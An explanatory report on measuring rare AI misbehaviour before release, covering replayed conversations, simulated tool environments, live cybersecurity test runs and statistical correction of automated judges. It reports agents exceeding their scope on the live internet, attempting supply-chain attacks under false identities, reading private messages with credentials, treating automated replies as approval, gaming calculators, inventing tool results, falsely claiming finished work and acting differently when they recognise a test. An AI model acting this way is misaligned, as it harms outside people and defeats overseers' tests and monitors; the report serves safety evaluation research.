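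Before release, a developer can do a similar check with the previous model. Replaying GPT-5.2's conversations with GPT-5.2 itself and comparing the replayed answers with its real ones shows how much error the environment introduces for that model. The check provides no information about kinds of misbehaviour that the previous model never shows.

Using older conversations may also add avoidable error. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical category varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI changed the product's instructions during those weeks. The researchers suggest using only the most recent conversations, which they did not do in this study.

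### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will understate how often the model misbehaves in use. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness".

Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways on replays of GPT-5.2's own conversations. They showed complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. They also had a monitor search the model's written reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. A second monitor looked for metagaming, a broader category that covers any reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the answer.

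| Measure | Real traffic | Replay | Ordinary tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% and 26.8% in two groups of alignment tests, 0% in capability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The replay is much closer to real traffic than the ordinary tests are, partly because the ordinary tests are so easy to spot. They include a mathematics competition and programming exercises, and the classifier mostly relied on obvious clues such as exam-style questions. The 5% of real conversations that it mistook for tests often involved homework or users trying out the model.

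The replay also produced fewer mentions of testing than real traffic did, about 21 in 300,000 against 54. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* thinks the rate is lower in replays without simulated tools because models often start to mention testing when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. If the replay has fewer such surprises, it may also understate misbehaviour, since unexpected tool failures often lead to it, according to Williams and colleagues.

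Another commenter asked whether the situations that make a model suspicious are the same ones that matter for safety. For rare harms, this is the most important question, and it can't be answered from averages. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 gives the model an opportunity to do serious harm, and the model always recognises the replayed version as a test and therefore behaves well. The overall share of recognised tests would rise by only 0.01 percentage points, but the replay would miss all of the serious harm.

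The close match may not last with newer models either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of the company's internal coding work. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Some of the gap may therefore reflect differences between models. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, showed awareness in 2.8% of the same replayed tasks.

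### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't use this method as it stands, because OpenAI doesn't share its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tested WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. Its conversations date from 2023 and 2024, when volunteers got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

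GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final answer for each of 100,000 WildChat conversations. The resulting rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. Williams and colleagues also used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, and were right 64% of the time.

An average error of 2.44 is surprisingly small for conversations that are two or three years old. One reason may be that the model and the judge are the same in both cases, and only the conversations differ. The environment error in the private replays also limits how much more accurate those replays can be.

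Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and several of the deception categories depend on it. When the judge couldn't see the reasoning, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a blog post published with the study, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) give higher figures for the same comparison, 3.6 with the reasoning and 4.0 without it. They explain that they analysed more models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3 to the paper's three. The post's list of categories is also slightly different. Each figure is an average error over a few dozen forecasts, so a few bad forecasts can change it noticeably.

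WildChat forecasts were least accurate in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. These include calculator hacking, inventing tool results and falsely claiming to have finished work. They report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average of 3.6, since these six are most of the eight misalignment categories. They also report that 95% of all WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate, so a few extreme misses probably account for most of the 37-fold difference.

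The weakness is plausible because WildChat contains almost no work of this kind. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting. Even so, GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat about as often as in real use. An old conversation can still trigger a new kind of misbehaviour if the only trigger needed is a calculation.

Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four developers and used GPT-5.4 to flag misaligned answers. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long conversations designed to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked these eleven models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.97.

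Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal something general about a model that also predicts serious misbehaviour, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as made-up facts. If the first is right, it would be very useful for estimating rare harms, because common faults are easy to count. But 10,000 conversations are too few to measure serious misbehaviour directly, so the WildChat results can't show which explanation is right.

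### Failures too rare to appear

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, 200,000 replays contain one case on average.

Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. Replaying a million conversations would miss it about 90% of the time. Having a 95% chance of seeing it at least once would require replaying about 30 million.

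New kinds of misbehaviour have to be more common to be detected. Williams and colleagues assume that their search finds every new type that appears at least ten times in the sample. A type with a rate of 2.9 per 100,000 would appear about 20 times on average in 700,000 real answers from GPT-5.4, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. They found no new type, and conclude that none was more common than 2.9 per 100,000. A replay of 200,000 answers before release would support the same conclusion only for rates above about 10 per 100,000. Both conclusions depend on the assumption about the search, and calculator hacking is the only evidence for that assumption.

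More replays lower these floors but don't remove the bias caused by the replay environment. If the replay understates a behaviour by a factor of 21, as it did for calculator hacking, 200,000 clean replays are compatible with a real rate as high as about 31 per 100,000, not the limit of 1.5 that the rule of three gives. Williams and colleagues suggest reaching rarer failures by replaying more of the conversations likely to cause them and then weighting the results. This wouldn't remove the bias either, and it can't help with a failure that no past conversation would trigger.

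### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has published forecasts of this kind for later models, but it is hard to tell how accurate they were. In April 2026, before the study appeared, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* estimated that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's answers, or 56 per 100,000, would violate the company's harassment policy. OpenAI warned that such estimates sometimes had significant biases. They also covered the model without the filters and other safeguards around it, so OpenAI expected fewer violations in real use.

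OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) forecast 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 answers for GPT-5.6 Sol, less than a sixth of the earlier estimate for GPT-5.5. The card also predicts that the two models will produce about the same amount of disallowed content on average, so the drop in the harassment figure probably reflects changes in the measurement more than in the models. OpenAI had changed its replay software so much since making the GPT-5.5 forecasts that it could not fairly compare them with GPT-5.5's real traffic. That comparison is the fifth step of the method, and being able to make it is the main advantage of a numerical forecast over an ordinary test score.

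The GPT-5.6 card includes the check with the previous model, in which OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own conversations and compared the results with its real answers. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. Chance could explain most of the errors for disallowed content, but several of those for misaligned behaviour were too large for that.

To predict changes, OpenAI now compares a replay of the new model with a replay of the old one, instead of with the old model's real traffic. If replays miss half the violations for both models, the ratio between them is still right. The correction is sensible, but it fails if the environment affects the two models differently.

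By this comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol would produce disallowed sexual content about 40% more often than GPT-5.5, and unsafe mental health answers about 40% less often. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% level without adjusting for the number of categories, so up to one in ten categories with no real change would look significant by chance. The replay showed no calculator hacking, but given the earlier miss, real traffic would be a much better test of whether GPT-5.6 Sol has stopped doing it.

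The GPT-6 Astra card from September has no such forecast for ChatGPT in its main sections on disallowed content and alignment. OpenAI instead forecast how Astra would behave as a coding agent for its employees, where a single replayed answer can involve hundreds of tool calls.

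## Agents with tools: simulated environments and live runs

A developer can regenerate a chat answer 200,000 times without affecting anyone. An agent runs commands, edits files, logs in to accounts and sends data over networks, and the result of each step shapes the next. To repeat a run faithfully, an evaluator has to restore the files, accounts and network services to their original state and keep them behaving realistically for possibly hundreds of steps. If the reproduced environment gives a wrong response once in 1,000 steps, a 300-step run has a 26% chance of containing at least one wrong response.

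Long runs are also expensive. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, built a simulated company network for agents to break into. *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* (Mathur) reports a median cost of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra. Measuring a rate of one in 1,000 to within 10% takes about 100,000 runs, or about $17 million at that price.

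Williams and colleagues rule out giving an unreleased model unrestricted access to live systems, because any harmful action it took during the test would do real harm.

### A language model in place of the tools

They used about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent based on GPT-5.4. As in the ChatGPT replays, a newer model, here GPT-5.5, continued each session from a user's message. Whenever it called a tool, another language model wrote the tool's response. This simulator had four aids:

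- The original session. If GPT-5.5 makes the same call as GPT-5.4 did, it can get the same result, including any outage or failed connection. For a similar call, the simulator adapts the old result.
- The code as it stood at the time, in an isolated copy. The simulator can run commands that need no network and return their actual output.
- A database of tool calls and responses from other sessions, which shows what a tool's output normally looks like.
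- Read-only access to network services, so that the simulator can look up what a request would probably have returned without changing anything.

To test how realistic the simulations were, Williams and colleagues showed a second model the beginning of a session and two continuations in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulation used none of the four aids, the second model wrongly picked the simulated continuation 11.6% of the time. When it used all four, the rate was 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

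That is a large improvement, and the second model could also have used differences between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 as clues. But Williams and colleagues had tuned the simulator's instructions against this same model over eight rounds, while also strengthening it. The simulator and the second model were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have learned similar patterns for what a tool's output looks like. A different model, or an experienced programmer, might still tell simulated output from real output.

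### Why a realistic run can give the wrong rate

The second model judges whether a run looks real, but the rate of harm depends on how often each realistic event happens. Suppose a service fails in 2% of real sessions, and the agent does something harmful after one failure in 100 and never otherwise. The true rate is 2 in 10,000. If the simulated service fails in only 0.5% of sessions, almost every simulated session will still look normal, because most real sessions contain no failure. But the replay will give a rate of 0.5 in 10,000, a quarter of the true rate.

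The aids also help least with some of the most harmful actions. If the new model tries something that the old one never did, the original session has no response to copy. Read-only access can show what is stored in an account, but not whether an attempt to change it would have succeeded. The simulator then has to make up the outcome, which can determine whether the agent stops or goes further. Commands that affect only the copied code are an exception, since the simulator can run them.

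Comparing rates gives more direct evidence. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its rates of misbehaviour were only just within the margin of error of the real ones. This is encouraging, but it is the easiest case for the simulator, because a model replaying its own work is likely to repeat many of its earlier tool calls. The comparison also covers only behaviour common enough to count.

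OpenAI later ran a simulation of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on internal coding tasks. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, from the software security company Socket, reports that a monitor raised 34 flags for more severe misbehaviour by Astra in 54,218 tasks, and 73 for Sol. The flagged actions included using a service's credentials to read private messages and getting around a safeguard on a live product. If the flags are independent events, a count of 34 has a relative error of about 17%. An evaluator could hardly get that precision from live runs, but the 17% doesn't include any bias from the simulator.

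### Live runs at the UK AI Security Institute

In July 2026, AISI ran seven models on two simulated networks, 122 runs in all. The agents had a real internet connection so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test, some aimed at real people. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, but a human maintainer refused it.

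Ten of the 122 runs, or 8.2%, included at least one such action, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 15%. This estimate applies to this mix of models, these two challenges and these settings.

The settings were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity in the public versions of the models, and had asked the agents to attack only the simulated networks. The instructions named some systems as off limits but did not explain how the agents could use the internet, as OpenAI points out in its account. In some runs, an error in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable to the agent unless it went beyond its scope. AISI doesn't think this fully explains the behaviour, because agents sometimes acted the same way when they had what they needed.

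The mix of models matters just as much. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounts for 9 of the 10 affected runs:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to about 7% |

If AISI had run all seven models equally often, these shares would give an overall figure of 3.4% instead of 8.2%.

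All of these intervals assume independent runs, but one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. AISI traces most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity. If the ten affected runs came from only three independent decisions, the relative error would be about 58% instead of 32%. Evaluators can prevent this kind of carryover in a simulated network by resetting it after every run, which they can't do on the live internet.

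### Harm from the test itself

AISI found no resulting harm in the real world, though it says several attempts failed only because the people targeted were vigilant. The activity began on 25 July. AISI's security team noticed it on 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour.

Stopping is the right response, but it can distort an estimate. If an evaluator stops at the first harmful run and reports one divided by the number of runs, the estimate for a true rate of one in 1,000 will be about seven times too high on average, because some tests stop very early. AISI's figure is less affected because a later review of all 122 runs found the other cases.

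In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open, so the tests were unintentionally live runs. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed.

Anthropic admits that its testing before release had not warned of misalignment this severe. Its tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that was impossible to solve within its scope and that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of reality. The live runs revealed a failure that the planned tests had missed, but there were too few runs to measure its rate well.

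### A fully simulated version

AISI also studied the behaviour in a simulation, where it put no one else's systems at risk. It tested GPT-6 Astra there before OpenAI released the model on 3 September, again with the cyber classifiers off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. The percentages for Astra and Sol match 14 and 3 attacks in 48 runs. If each model had 48 runs, the 95% intervals are about 17% to 44% for Astra and 1% to 17% for Sol.

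According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, AISI chose the test's starting point by first giving the model a summary of earlier failed attempts. Like importance sampling, this makes a rare behaviour common enough to study. But nobody knows how likely such a starting point is in reality, so AISI can't weight the results to estimate how often the behaviour really occurs.

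The simulated supervisor may also have raised Astra's rate. Astra often requested permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A real supervisor might well have refused, so a more realistic simulated one could have lowered Astra's rate without changing those of Sol and GPT-5.5, which never requested permission. But the reply can't explain all of Astra's attacks. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed attacks on other targets.

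### From a test to a rate in ordinary use

The tests differ enormously in the rates they give, even for the same model:

| Test | What counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, live internet | Any unsanctioned action | 2.9% of runs | Not tested | 21% of runs |
| AISI, simulated | A completed supply-chain attack | 6.3% of runs | 29.2% of runs | Not reported |
| OpenAI, simulated coding tasks | A flag for more severe misbehaviour | 0.13 per 100 tasks | 0.06 per 100 tasks | Not tested |

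Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol in AISI's simulation, but received about half as many flags as Sol on OpenAI's coding tasks. Because the order of the models reverses, no single conversion factor could turn one set of results into the other.

A rate in ordinary use would have to combine three quantities for every kind of situation that an agent meets:

rate = sum over situations of (share of sessions) × (chance of a harmful action) × (chance that the safeguards miss it).

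AISI's tests estimate the middle quantity, the attack rate, for a few situations. Suppose one session in 100,000 resembles AISI's simulated test, Astra attacks in 29.2% of those sessions, and the safeguards miss one attack in ten. This situation would then add about 3 harmful actions per 10 million sessions. If one session in 1,000 resembled the test, the situation would add 100 times as many, although the test result would be the same.

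Records of real use could supply the first quantity, but the estimate depends on which records are searched. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found six runs with unauthorised access to real systems, or about 4 per 100,000. After finding a seventh run, it searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no further cases as severe. Seven in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million, almost 3,000 times lower. Neither rate describes ordinary use, because the first collection was all cybersecurity tests and the second was mostly tests, training runs and internal logs. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is asking Claude to carry out a cyberattack, but these figures can't be used to estimate how often it happens there.

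Evaluators need to know whether agents behave the same way in a simulation as on live systems. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 incident as a simulation, and the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, but only after stating that the environment was simulated. They might not have done so if they had believed it was real.

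Anthropic also restarted the original incident from various points and edited the evidence that Mythos 5 saw. Clearer evidence that the internet was real hardly changed the model's behaviour, and it stopped only when that evidence was unambiguous. By contrast, Opus 4.7, which had attacked a real company in another incident, went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The correction from simulated to real conditions therefore depends on the model and on which detail is unrealistic. Uncertainty remains even in a live environment, because AISI can't tell how far the agents in its July runs believed that they were in a test.

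Measuring the third quantity requires tests with the safeguards switched on. Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with its Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the incidents it studied in depth, but so small a sample is also compatible with safeguards that miss as many as 63% of such incidents.

These estimates still leave out situations that nobody has thought to test. AISI built its simulation around failures it already knew about and calls finding new ones an urgent, unsolved problem.

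Monitoring agents in real use would measure the overall rate more directly, though only after release. OpenAI now monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools. But the count depends on how accurate the monitor is. New monitors that Anthropic tested, which read a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

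## A cheap judge corrected by a few trusted labels

An automated judge can label every output in a large test, while trusted reviewers have time to label only a small fraction. Labelling involves the same trade-off as choosing how to run the model. The judge's labels give an estimate with little sampling error, but it may be biased. Using only the reviewers' labels reduces the bias but makes the sampling error large.

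### How a judge's errors distort a low rate

Let p be the true rate of harmful outputs. Let r be the judge's recall, the share of harmful outputs that it flags, and f its false-positive rate, the share of harmless outputs that it flags by mistake. On average, the judge flags

measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p).

Suppose the true rate is 0.1%, the judge's recall is 90%, and its false-positive rate is 0.1%. The judge correctly flags 0.09% of all outputs and wrongly flags about 0.1%, so the measured rate is about 0.19%, nearly twice the true rate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, even a judge with a false-positive rate of only 1 in 10,000 gives a measured rate about 11 times the true rate.

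The two kinds of error can also cancel out. When the true rate is about 1%, the first judge misses as many harmful outputs as it flags harmless ones by mistake. An evaluator who checked the judge on such data would find its measured rate accurate, and might then trust the judge when the true rate is much lower and the measured rate is far too high.

The replays of ChatGPT conversations depend on judges in this range. Williams and colleagues report extremist content in 0.8 per 100,000 of GPT-5.2's real answers. A judge that wrongly flagged one answer in 125,000 would produce that rate even if none of the answers contained extremist content.

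*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) concludes from the same formula that false positives matter much more than recall when violations are rare. False positives add about f/p to the relative error, and this grows without limit as p falls, while missed violations can subtract at most 100%. But relative error can make underestimates look less serious than they are. A judge with 1% recall and no false positives has a relative error of only 99%, even though its estimate is 100 times too low.

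### Subtracting the false positives

Solving the formula for the true rate gives

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It is exact if r and f are known, but an evaluator has to estimate them from outputs that trusted reviewers have also labelled.

When the true rate is low, a small error in estimating f can cause a large relative error in the corrected rate. In the second example, the measured rate is 10.9 per 100,000 and f is 10 per 100,000. If the evaluator estimates f as 9 per 100,000, the corrected rate is 2.1 per 100,000, about twice the true rate, and an estimate of 11 makes the corrected rate negative.

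Estimating the judge's false positive rate, f, to within 10% takes about 100 false positives, which requires a million trusted labels on randomly chosen harmless outputs. Even then, the corrected estimate of the harmful-output rate would have a relative error of about 110%. Reducing that error to 10% would take about 120 million trusted labels. Reviewers would need only 10 million if they ignored the judge and counted harmful outputs themselves.

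A better judge is also expensive to verify. By the rule of three, showing that its false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000 requires testing it on about 300,000 harmless outputs and finding no false positives. Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) put the price of an expert oncologist's labelling at up to $500 an hour in *Metric Match*. At that price and one minute per label, 300,000 labels would cost $2.5 million. Even then, if 1 in 100,000 outputs is actually harmful, a false-positive rate just under the limit could nearly double the measured rate of harm.

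Unell and colleagues have a method for choosing which items people should label when estimating how closely a judge's scores correlate with human ones. They report that it needs about a third fewer labels than random selection. But a judge can agree well with experts on ordinary answers and still raise too many false alarms to measure how often a rare harm occurs.

Reviewers can correct for false positives with far fewer trusted labels by reading only the outputs the judge flags. In 10 million outputs, the judge in the second example flags about 1,090, of which 90 are harmful. Labeling all 1,090 estimates the rate of harmful outputs that the judge catches, with a relative error of about 10%. Dividing that rate by the judge's recall gives an estimate of the true rate.

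There is no such shortcut for recall, because the ten harmful outputs the judge misses are among almost 10 million that it did not flag. An evaluator can instead test the judge on a collection of known harmful outputs, but the result applies only to the kinds of harm in the collection.

### How Pinterest measures violations

The image-sharing platform Pinterest estimates every day what share of views went to content that violates a given policy. Dobi and colleagues describe a system in which a risk score that takes little compute determines which items to examine, a large language model labels them, and people check some of the labels.

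The risk scores come from Pinterest's existing safety models. The chance of selecting an item is proportional to

views × (risk score + floor),

where the floor is a small positive constant that keeps every viewed item selectable. Items without a score, such as new ones, can get the day's median. The estimate then divides by the selection probability:

prevalence = Σ (views × violation / selection probability) / Σ (views / selection probability).

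The sums run over the selected items, and "violation" is 1 if the item is a violation and 0 otherwise. If two items have equal views but risk scores of 0.5 and 0.01, the first is about 50 times as likely to be sampled but gets about a fiftieth of the weight. This is importance sampling applied to existing items. A poor risk score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

The system has run daily for more than a year in several policy areas, typically sampling 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in each. In three of these areas, using the score raised the share of violating items in the sample by factors of 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4, compared with selecting by views alone. Dobi and colleagues also claim that labelling with the language model is about 15 times faster than with human reviewers alone and costs less than a tenth as much.

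The weights do not remove errors in those labels. Pinterest reports the uncorrected rate unless the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or the gap between the model's labels and people's labels becomes large enough to look like a real trend. In either case it applies the Rogan–Gladen correction. If the measured rate is 1 in 1,000, the first threshold is a false-positive rate of 1 in 10,000, and 30,000 clean labels are enough to show that the judge's rate is lower. If the measured rate is 1 in 100,000, the same check would take 3 million clean labels.

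Pinterest draws the items for human checking from the same weighted sample. This matters because the judge may make more mistakes on popular or risky items, and error rates measured on conveniently chosen test cases would then be wrong.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. In one policy area, a majority vote of three language-model labels had a false-positive rate 2.7 percentage points lower than a single trained reviewer's, judged against experts' decisions, so the reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the acceptable items. The test set may have contained many borderline cases, so the reviewer's false-positive rate on ordinary content could be much lower. Even so, reviewers' labels are useful for measuring a rare harm only if their false-positive rate is well below the harm's frequency.

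The choice of judge also matters. In the same test, the recall of individual language models ranged from 14 percentage points below the single reviewer's to 4 points above it. Dobi and colleagues report that in many policy areas, labelling decisions and changes in the mix of topics cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling error does. Labelling more items with the same judge won't remove the variation from those two sources.

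### What the simulations tested

Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential, so Dobi and colleagues published a simulation with invented data. It has 300,000 items, and violating ones receive 0.48% of views. With 10,000 labels, using the risk score raised the share of violating items in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9%. The range containing 95% of the estimates became 46% narrower. Without the score, the same improvement would have required about 3.4 times as many labels.

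Relying more heavily on the score can make estimates less precise. When Dobi and colleagues raised the score to the fourth power, violating items made up 20% of the sample, but the range of estimates was 2.9 times wider than with the plain score because a few low-scoring items had very large weights. They recommend relying on the score only as much as needed to find enough violations.

Pinterest also tested less accurate scores, which might occur when new kinds of content appear. In the worst case the range widened by 63%, while the average estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth. The effective sample size hardly changed, so Pinterest also tracks the number of violations in the sample.

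These tests include very few violations that the score misses. The simulation draws the scores of violating items from a distribution in which only about three in a million are below 0.1, or about 1.5% in the worst case. The simulation's floor is one in a million, so a violating item with a score of 0 would be a million times less likely to enter the sample than an equally popular one with a score of 1.

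The simulated violations are also fairly common. At a rate of 1 in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 items selected by views alone would contain 0.1 violations on average, and an elevenfold improvement would raise that to about one. Pinterest's real violations can't all be that rare either. Dobi and colleagues report that in one policy area, 10,000 labels a day are typically enough to detect a 5% change from one week to the next, which would require roughly 900 violating items in each day's sample.

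To find estimates that depend on a few heavily weighted violations, the system repeatedly resamples the day's items and measures how much each one affects the estimate. If the estimate moves enough to trigger an alert, the language model relabels the items, and experts review the most influential ones it marked as violations.

This is a sensible check against false alarms with large weights. But it can't detect when a day's estimate is too low because a heavily weighted violation never entered the sample. Reviewing only apparent violations may also push the published figures down, since experts remove false alarms without adding the violations the model missed.

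### Applying the design to AI transcripts

Williams and colleagues propose a similar approach for failures too rare to appear in their replays. An evaluator could use a risk score to choose which conversations to replay and which of the resulting answers reviewers should read.

In their example, a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, so a 95% chance of seeing it requires about 30 million random replays. If the riskiest 1% of conversations contained 90% of the failures, about 333,000 replays from that 1% would give the same chance. In an estimate of the overall failure rate, each failure found there would count a hundredth as much as one found in a random sample.

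The score would have to predict the failure from the conversation alone, before the new model has answered. Pinterest's models have an easier task because they score content that already exists. If nobody has seen the failure before, there are also no examples to learn the score from.

Choosing which transcripts to read is easier, but a single low-scoring transcript can still distort the estimate. Suppose 10 out of a million transcripts are harmful, and nine are among the 1,000 with the highest scores. Reviewers read half of those 1,000, so each counts as two. They also read 500 of the remaining 999,000, so each counts as 1,998. If the tenth harmful transcript is among those 500, it adds 1,998 to the estimated number of harmful transcripts.

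On average, the reviewers find 4.5 of the nine high-scoring harmful transcripts, which gives an estimate of 9 per million. They read the tenth harmful transcript in only about one test in 2,000, and then the estimate jumps to roughly 2,000 per million, about 200 times the true rate. Pinterest's check would flag that result, and experts would confirm the harm is real, but the evaluator still couldn't tell whether the transcript was the only one of its kind or one of about 2,000.

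If the tenth transcript is also the only severe one, nearly every test will miss most of the expected harm. Weighting the selection of transcripts by severity, as engineers do, helps only if severe cases can be identified from the score.

A harder problem is harm that neither the judge nor the human reviewers recognise, because trusted labels can't correct for it. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deceptive or strategic behaviour often depends on the model's written reasoning revealing its intent. Future models may reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intent. Reviewers who read the same transcript as the judge would then lack the same evidence. If they also label the output harmless, it adds nothing to the estimate, whatever its weight.

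### Combining the judge's labels with the reviewers'

Some methods estimate the rate from both sets of labels together. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and four co-authors introduced in 2023, does not need separate estimates of recall and false positives. A later version, PPI++, uses the formula

reviewers' rate in the small set + λ × (judge's rate in the large set − judge's rate in the small set).

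This is the control variate method from engineering, with the judge as the approximate model and λ as the coefficient. With plenty of judge labels and the best λ, the variance therefore falls by a fraction roughly equal to the judge's precision times its recall.

In the first example, with a true rate of 0.1%, the judge's precision is 47% and its recall 90%, so the variance falls by about 43%, as it would with 1.7 times as many trusted labels. In the second example, the precision is only 8%, and the gain is equivalent to 8% more trusted labels. If the evaluator has labeled 10,000 outputs, of which 0.1 are harmful on average, an extra 8% makes no practical difference.

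In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) model the judge's errors explicitly. Their method looks for the combination of true rate, judge recall and judge false-positive rate that makes all the observed labels most probable. It restricts the judge's recall and false-positive rate to 75% credible intervals calculated from the outputs that both the judge and the reviewers have labelled. These intervals narrow as the number of trusted labels grows.

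The restriction keeps a handful of trusted labels from suggesting an implausible judge, which lowers the variance, but it adds bias if a range excludes the real value. Shen and colleagues analyse a simplified version in which the evaluator fixes both error rates in advance. When the evaluator's values are slightly wrong, the bias is proportional to

p × (error in recall) + (1 − p) × (error in false-positive rate).

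At a true rate of 1 in 100,000, an error in the false-positive rate matters about 100,000 times as much as an equally large error in recall. Holding the error rates fixed helps most when trusted labels are scarce. The bias does not shrink with more data, so an unrestricted fit eventually does better.

Shen and colleagues compared their full method with PPI++ and other estimators on public data. In one test, they estimated how often Alpaca-7B, an early chat model, gave unsafe answers, using a much larger model as the judge. In another, they estimated how often a small model misclassified toxic comments. The full method's mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than that of the other estimators, a reduction equivalent to adding about 10% more trusted labels.

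A second version divides the outputs into groups by the judge's confidence and estimates the error rates separately in each. It reduced the mean squared error by up to about 23% for toxic comments and 30% for unsafe answers. In most tests, it assigned more of the trusted labels to groups where the judge's confidence was lower. This could be a weakness for rare harms, because reviewers would see few of the harmful outputs that the judge labels harmless with high confidence.

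These experiments did not test either prediction-powered inference or the new method at a failure rate known to be below 1%. The main synthetic tests used failure rates of 40% to 60%, and the models in the tests on public data probably also failed far more than 1% of the time. The lowest rate in any synthetic test was 1%, and only the basic version of the new method was tested at that rate.

The method did badly when the true rate was 1%, even with a judge that had 99% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. With 100 trusted labels and 10,000 from the judge, the average estimate was 1.8%. The mean squared error was about 0.006. Simply taking the share of harmful outputs among the 100 trusted labels would give an error of about 0.0001, some 60 times lower. A few wildly wrong estimates probably explain most of the difference, since at a true rate of 2% the method did somewhat better than simple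 counting. At 1%, there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 trusted labels is for a harmful output, in which case they provide no information about the judge's recall.
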